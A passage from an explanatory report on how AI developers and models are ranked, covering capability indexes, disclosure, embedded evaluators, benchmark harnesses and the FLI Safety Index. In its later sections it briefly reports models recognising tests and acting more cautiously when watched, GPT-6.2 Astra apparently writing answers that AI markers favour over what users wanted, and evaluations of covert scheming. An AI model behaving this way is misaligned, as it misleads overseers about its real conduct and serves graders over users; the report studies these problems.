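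Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

On 16 June, in the middle of this period, Artificial Analysis published a new version of its index that gave more weight to long, multi-step tasks. Fable 5 ranked first with 60 points, though Artificial Analysis noted that the model was unavailable. It named Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, as the most intelligent model that people could use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55.

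Whether an analyst counted Fable 5 made a large difference:

| Index | Lead if Fable 5 counts | Lead if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, 16 June | Anthropic by 5 | Anthropic by 1 |
| Epoch, data of 1 September | Anthropic by 0.8 | OpenAI by 4.0 |

Both answers are defensible. Fable 5 was good evidence of what Anthropic could build, which matters most for a ranking of who might reach AGI, but a customer choosing a model that week needed the list without it. On Epoch's index, the government's order determined which company that customer would have found in first place.

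### What developers publish and what they keep

Developers tell outsiders much more about some things than others:

| Subject | What outsiders can learn | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | OpenAI's total power use, large contracts, company filings | How much compute went into each model |
| Training data | General descriptions | Exact sources and amounts |
| Model size | The size of open-weight models, which anyone can count | The size of most closed models |
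| Test results | Scores that the developer picks for a release | Most scores of internal models |
| Internal use of AI | Figures on how staff use agents, from some companies | Most evidence of how much this speeds up research |

Developers were already keeping size, data and compute secret in 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety. OpenAI now publishes more than its rivals about internal use of AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on data from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's work, but uses little from Anthropic because it had not released data of the same detail and quality.

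The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how open companies are. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each developer out of 100, using 100 indicators that cover how the company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it.

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, covered ten companies, and the highest scores were only 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell to 40, from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each and shared no information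 about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. The thirteen companies average 40, but without those two, which scored lowest, the other eleven average about 45. Adding them therefore explains about 5 points of the 18-point drop. The stricter indicators probably explain some of the rest, so it is hard to tell how much less companies actually disclosed.

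Analysts can sometimes measure a developer even when its transparency score is low. xAI tied for the lowest score, yet satellite images of its data centres helped Epoch estimate its compute. Such images can't reveal a training dataset or an unreleased model.

### What one disclosure makes possible

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record it had used internally for years. It shows how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining and before any later training.

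A model reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI calculates it on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, e^(−loss) gives the typical probability for the right token. The last column summarises the account of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*:

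| Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the right token | What Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | He expects further transformative abilities but does not know which |

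Two days after OpenAI's post, METR used the record to estimate how fast pretraining loss was falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's internal model.

An outsider can now estimate when OpenAI might reach the next level, which wasn't possible with any public benchmark. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new pace and nearly three years at the old one.

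In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's gains in that period came from later training stages and the move to reasoning models.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation of the sevenfold figure. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view OpenAI was catching up, and the pace could slow again when it finished. OpenAI partly agrees. It attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research, though it adds that AI has made meaningful design contributions to the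 most recent models.

If gw is right, the old pace is a poor baseline because it was unusually slow. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to about 0.76 over roughly four years, an average of about 0.06 a year. The recent pace is two to three times that average, which is still a large acceleration but much less than sevenfold. The faster period also covers only about nine months, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.

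Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's scale, as they appear to be, the gap equals more than a year and a half of normal progress. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

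Comparing companies is harder than following one, because each developer tests on different text and may split it into different tokens. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because OpenAI let it use the same test data and the two companies split text the same way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can therefore compare the two companies' pretraining, but only for this pair.

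Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Since OpenAI's test data are private, readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but probably not their heights. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He is more doubtful about using it to set limits on development, partly because developers could respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

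Pachocki had proposed such limits, and he acknowledged that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. An investor or rival could also use the record to rank the companies, although it was not meant for that.

### What the law requires

New laws oblige developers to disclose more, but mostly about safety:

| Law | In force | What the public gets | What only officials get |
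|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use; serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | A summary of training data | Details such as model size, training compute and energy use |

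California's SB 53 comes closest to covering unreleased models. It defines a large developer as one that has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Large developers must assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally and send summaries to the state's emergency services office. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so analysts can't get them through records requests. Companies may also black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish.

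The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories fill in a standard form about each model, but most of the technical answers go to the EU's AI Office, which must keep them confidential. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

None of these laws requires developers to publish how many chips they have, how large their models are or how their best internal models score. Officials in Brussels may be able to compare developers on model size and training compute, but the public cannot.

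### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also begun to let outside researchers work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks, and encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

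OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can remove confidential information; findings from staff conversations need its formal confirmation or independent evidence |
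| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can ask to remove other non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

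Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows why these arrangements add little to public rankings. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the agreement bars Transluce from publishing anything about internal-only models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

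Apollo has similar rights to explain its limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Critics argue that OpenAI has offered less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI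 replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Transluce supports the general point that outside access is limited, describing its own as not comparable to an employee's.

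Analysts with good access may still be unable to publish everything they learn, as METR's earlier study of Anthropic shows. The study took 11 weeks and began before the October arrangement. Its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR saw staff surveys, training compute, data on algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 key people. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

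METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

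The estimated acceleration was about 1.7-fold with only public models and about 1.9-fold with internal models included, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi argues that the public scores alone could be explained by a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The internal scores make that explanation much harder to defend.

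METR also compared Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private version. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

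The numbers are almost the same, but readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was clearly below a level it may already have reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but said Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

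### The case for secrecy

Developers have serious reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that malicious people could use some of it and that some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators are meant to solve this by seeing the withheld evidence and publishing their conclusions.

After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

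The safety argument for withholding information is strong for methods, because a description of a better training technique could help every rival, including those that take less care. It is weaker for results, which rankers need. Rivals can learn from a loss figure or an index score how far ahead a developer is, but not how it got there. Publishing results still carries some risk, because it could push rivals to spend more.

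OpenAI's disclosure weakened the commercial argument for hiding results. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Zvi, suspected that METR's unedited report already contained Anthropic's loss figures. He argued that those figures could not be very sensitive if OpenAI had published its own. Zvi thought securities law might be the real obstacle. Anthropic had just listed its shares, was in a quiet period until 14 December, and could face lawsuits over figures missing from its prospectus. Anthropic published its curve ten days before that period ended.

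## When do published scores give the wrong order?

Even models that anyone can buy and test may change places in a ranking for reasons unrelated to their ability. Testers run them with different software, developers choose which results to publish, and indexes replace their tests. Most of these effects are small compared with the progress models make in a year, but they can change the order because the leading developers are usually only a few points apart.

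### The software around the model

A benchmark measures a model together with its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The harness makes the clearest difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Astra scored at best 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations.

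OpenAI had argued for the second method before Astra came out. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of the problem to the standard harness. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

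OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead of losing them. Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use them.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a way to compare models through the same minimal interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the standard harness had not treated the two companies equally. ARC Prize accepts that how well a model performs with its maker's own tools is a separate and legitimate question, and it has reported both results since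 September.

By November the choice of harness decided which company came first:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |

Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* report the November scores, which come from ARC Prize's tests. Anthropic's model ranks first of the four in one column and last in the other.

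With the provider's features, all four models score within 2.3 points of each other and close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra's own score varied by more than that, from 96.7% to 99.9%, depending only on how much reasoning ARC Prize told it to do. The standard harness separates the models much better, but it partly measures how well they cope with losing their earlier reasoning. Fable 5.2 copes better, but that doesn't make it the better puzzle-solver in ordinary use.

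Comparing scores from different columns causes larger errors. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage did this. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement in two months. Readers of ARC Prize's *Results* can make the same mistake, because it lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. Its score for Sol comes from the standard harness, while its score for Fable 5.2 matches the one with the provider's features.

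General features also differ from software written for a single benchmark. Live Science said rival developers could not access OpenAI's adapter, but TNW notes that it uses documented features that any customer can call. Nvidia went further and built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. That result partly reflects the work of Nvidia's engineers, so it would be a poor basis for ranking Anthropic.

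### Publishing only the best result

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score will tend to look stronger than it is. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, let a few developers test several variants in private and then choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

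Luck alone would give such a developer an advantage. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies of a model, and random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 5 points. The luckiest copy will on average score about 10 points above its true rating. By Arena's formula, voters would prefer a model that was truly 10 points better than its rival only about 51 times in 100. But the top two models on Arena's text board can be as little as two points apart, so an error of 10 points could change their order.

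Real variants differ from one another, so the developer can also pick the one whose style voters like best. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers got. Critics accused Meta of such a mismatch with Llama 4, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW.

Arena also treated developers unequally in other ways:

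- **Data.** Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data from users' votes, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to learn what voters like.
- **Exposure.** On some days Arena showed a Google or OpenAI model in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit developer.
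- **Removal.** Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models it removed without notice, 64% were open. Removing models can also make the remaining ratings less reliable, because the formula relies on comparisons that link all the models together.

Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, while others were at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its closed rivals. This is a good reason to be cautious about their view that Arena favoured certain companies. It matters less for their figures on the number of variants and the share of votes, which they could count or estimate from data.

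Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time. They also asked it to retire closed and open models at equal rates. Their data end in April 2025, so they can't show whether Arena's late-2026 ratings have the same bias.

Developers can be selective about which scores they report on other benchmarks too. Before launching Astra, OpenAI sent journalists a draft announcement that gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%, according to Live Science. ARC Prize's results list both scores, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better of two genuine runs.

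Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had also changed five other figures after publication. Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. But Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain any change to a published figure. Two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up, so not every edit favoured OpenAI.

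### When an index changes its tests

In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index a day later and version 4.3 later in the month. On the revised index, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53.

The version history that Artificial Analysis publishes, read alongside Astra's results on each test, suggests why the gap closed. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of the tests and worse on others:

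| Kind of test | Astra compared with Sol | What Artificial Analysis did |
|---|---|---|
| Long business projects | Better | Added AA-Briefcase at 15% in version 4.2 |
| Factual questions (AA-Omniscience) | Fewer invented answers | Raised the weight from 12% to 15% in version 4.2 |
| Banking support (τ³-Banking) | Worse | Dropped it in version 4.3 |
| Shorter office tasks (GDPval-AA) | Worse | Dropped it in version 5.0 |
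| Scientific programming (SciCode) | Worse | Dropped it in version 5.0 |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | Worse | Dropped it in version 5.0 |

The September changes probably helped Astra, because by October the index no longer included any of the four tests on which Astra had got worse. That doesn't mean Artificial Analysis wanted to help OpenAI. It said the new version had harder tasks and more private questions to make the index harder to game, which is reasonable. But Anthropic's five-point lead disappeared when the tests changed, so the lead was weak evidence that its model was better in general.

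Artificial Analysis has to replace its tests over time because a test is no longer useful for ranking the best models once they all answer nearly everything correctly. In January 2026 it dropped three tests for this reason, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 had scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.68%. Keeping that test would have given both companies nearly the same credit even if one company's model became much better at mathematics.

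Artificial Analysis revised its index more often as models improved. It used nine versions in 2026, four of them introduced in September. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Fable 5.1 fell from 66 to 53 during September because the tests got harder, so a chart that joined the two figures would make Anthropic appear to be getting worse. To follow a developer over time, readers need scores that the ranker has recalculated on one version. Epoch's index makes this easier because it keeps old and new models on one scale.

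### Leaked questions, suspicious models and AI judges

If a test's questions get into a model's training data, the model can learn the answers without becoming more capable. DeepLearning.AI's article gives this as one possible reason for the near-perfect scores on the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped. Leaks are hard to prove. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ARC-AGI-3's public games (13.3%) than on its official test (7.8%), but the public games may be easier. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of exposure directly. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar but not identical questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Private questions reduce the problem, and Artificial Analysis uses 657 unpublished tasks for its test of office workflows. But GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 15% of its index, are not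 private.

Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This can make a model rank too low or too high. Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business and tries to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that Fable 5.2 knew which test it was in and suspected that customer complaints and supplier failures were traps. It placed small orders to avoid risk and so missed bulk discounts. It also negotiated badly and struggled with memory, but a less suspicious model with the same business sense would probably have ranked higher. Tests of behaviour are more likely to rank a model too high, because it may act more carefully when it knows someone is watching than it would in ordinary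 use.

AI models do at least some of the marking in tests worth about 60% of the Artificial Analysis index, and a model may prefer answers written in its own family's style. In January, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge for one of these tests, GDPval-AA. AA-Briefcase now has a panel of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That mix should stop any one of those companies from gaining much over the other two. But if judges favour their own family, all three would still have an advantage over Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, which have no judge on the panel.

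Changing the AI marker can also affect scores without any favouritism. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older markers with one of OpenAI's newer models in August and corrected another test, most models moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Artificial Analysis chose the new marker because it agreed closely with human judgement, so the new scores are probably more accurate, and Meta's model had probably been ranked too low. According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra also seems very good at producing answers that AI markers score highly, even when they differ from what the user wanted. A panel of markers would not correct for this if they all rewarded the same things.

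### Who pays the rankers?

Several rankers have ties to the companies they rank, or to people with a financial interest in AI. Google DeepMind funded the research behind Epoch's index. Andrew Ng invested in Artificial Analysis, which DeepLearning.AI, the company he founded, disclosed in its article. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis partnered with Google DeepMind to launch a benchmark of work with complex visual files.

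There is little sign so far that these ties have changed the order. Google DeepMind, for instance, has rarely led Epoch's index. Epoch and Artificial Analysis publish their methods, so outsiders can check the weights and formulas. Keeping test questions private helps prevent leaks, but it also makes the questions harder to check, so readers must trust the ranker more.

A ranker can also depend on developers for something other than money. Arena gets early versions of models from the companies it ranks, and those companies get data on what users prefer. Singh and colleagues thought Arena's problems might have built up gradually through concessions to large developers, without anyone planning it. A list of investors would not show that kind of influence.

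ARC Prize's handling of Astra is a better example of independence. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra was the best model his organisation had ever tested. On the same day, ARC Prize published the 62.7% score beside the 99.9%, so readers could see how much of the headline figure came from the harness. It also published results for every reasoning level and the cost of each run.

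## What do rankings of safety practice measure?

A developer can have the best model and still manage its risks badly. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, released in July 2026, relies mainly on what companies publish, as other safety ratings do. It is therefore better evidence about their policies than about how safe their models are.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches its grades

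The institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company policies, model documentation, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company 35 questions about practices that companies rarely make public, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

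Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their fields. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The grades follow the American scale, in which an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0.

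| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
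| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+, according to the tables in the Future of Life Institute's full report. The institute's web page says that no company exceeds C-, which is true but makes the results look better than they were.

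The order of the top four companies hardly depends on how much each domain counts, because the higher-ranked of any two has at least as good a letter grade in every domain. The letter grades hide one exception, which is that OpenAI narrowly beat Anthropic on risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of risk. The weights matter more further down the ranking. Meta ranks fourth despite a D- for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba earned a C-. If that domain counted for about two-fifths of the total instead of a sixth, Alibaba would overtake Meta on these letter grades.

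### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

In the previous edition, in December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth, both with a D. Seven months later, Meta ranked fourth with a D+ and xAI seventh with an F.

Meta published a new safety framework in April 2026 with more detail on how its models could contribute to a catastrophe. It also ran more tests, and reviewers thought it took extreme risks more seriously after a change of leadership. However, one achievement the institute credits to Meta looks doubtful. In its summary, the institute praises Meta's bug bounties (rewards for finding faults) for covering catastrophic risks, but the evidence sheet given to reviewers describes the programme as restricted to privacy and security problems.

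xAI lost ground partly because of reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Its test results included nothing on whether its models could automate AI research, and its framework named nobody with the authority to stop a release. It also left the institute's survey unanswered, although it had answered in the previous edition. Some of the fall may reflect a change in the index, because this edition added an indicator for safety incidents. That effect was probably small, since reviewers had already marked companies down for incidents in December.

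### Policies, conduct or safe models?

Only four of the 37 indicators measure how models behave in tests. They share the current harms domain with five others, so a reviewer who weighted all nine equally would give the four benchmarks about 7% of the overall score. The results look quite different from the ranking:

| Model tested | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS average (lower is better) |
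|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai's GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

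HELM Safety tests whether models give harmful answers, such as help with violence or fraud. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM covers areas including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The last column averages six tests from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), including tests of lying under pressure and resistance to attacks on AI agents. Alibaba's average leaves out the test of attacks on agents, so it isn't fully comparable with the others.

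Alibaba's model came first on HELM Safety and Z.ai's came first on AIR-Bench, but both companies received a D- overall. Google's and xAI's models tied on three of the four benchmarks and xAI's did better on the other, yet Google's overall score was three times xAI's. Meta came fourth overall without a result on any of the benchmarks.

These benchmarks are limited evidence too. A model that refused every request would get full marks on AIR-Bench, because the benchmark contains only requests that a model should refuse. Good scores are also a poor guide to what happens once millions of people use a model. The reviewers therefore had reason to give xAI's real-world record more weight than Grok's test results.

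Some indicators measure conduct, and these can show where a company's practice differs from its policy. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI told the institute that OpenAI staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished their work.

Most of the other indicators depend on documents, such as a published safety framework, a description of how a model should behave, or a signed international pledge. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely reveal it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises business customers to treat the index as a guide to a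 company's governance rather than as a certificate for its products.

The index also can't show which company poses the greatest danger, because the institute applies the same standards to every company, however capable its models are. Anthropic received a C+ and Mistral an F, but Anthropic might still create more risk, even if it takes far more care, because its models are much more capable. Its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

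### The reviewers' discretion and the institute's views

The institute doesn't set weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can concentrate on a company's research and another on its published strategy. This lets experts use their knowledge, but nobody outside can recalculate the grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

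Averaging makes the large gaps between companies fairly reliable, but not the small ones. The overall grades appear to be rounded down, so OpenAI's 2.28 missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain. If there were four, one reviewer raising one grade by a single step, such as from C to C+, would add about 0.01 to the overall score. Two such changes would have given OpenAI the C+ it held in December, and one could have put Alibaba above Z.ai. The three leaders are much further apart, and their order hasn't changed since July 2025, when OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind, a change the institute announced in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

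The institute is a campaign group rather than a neutral observer, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute's own work. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, listed among the institute's projects, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. Another indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws.

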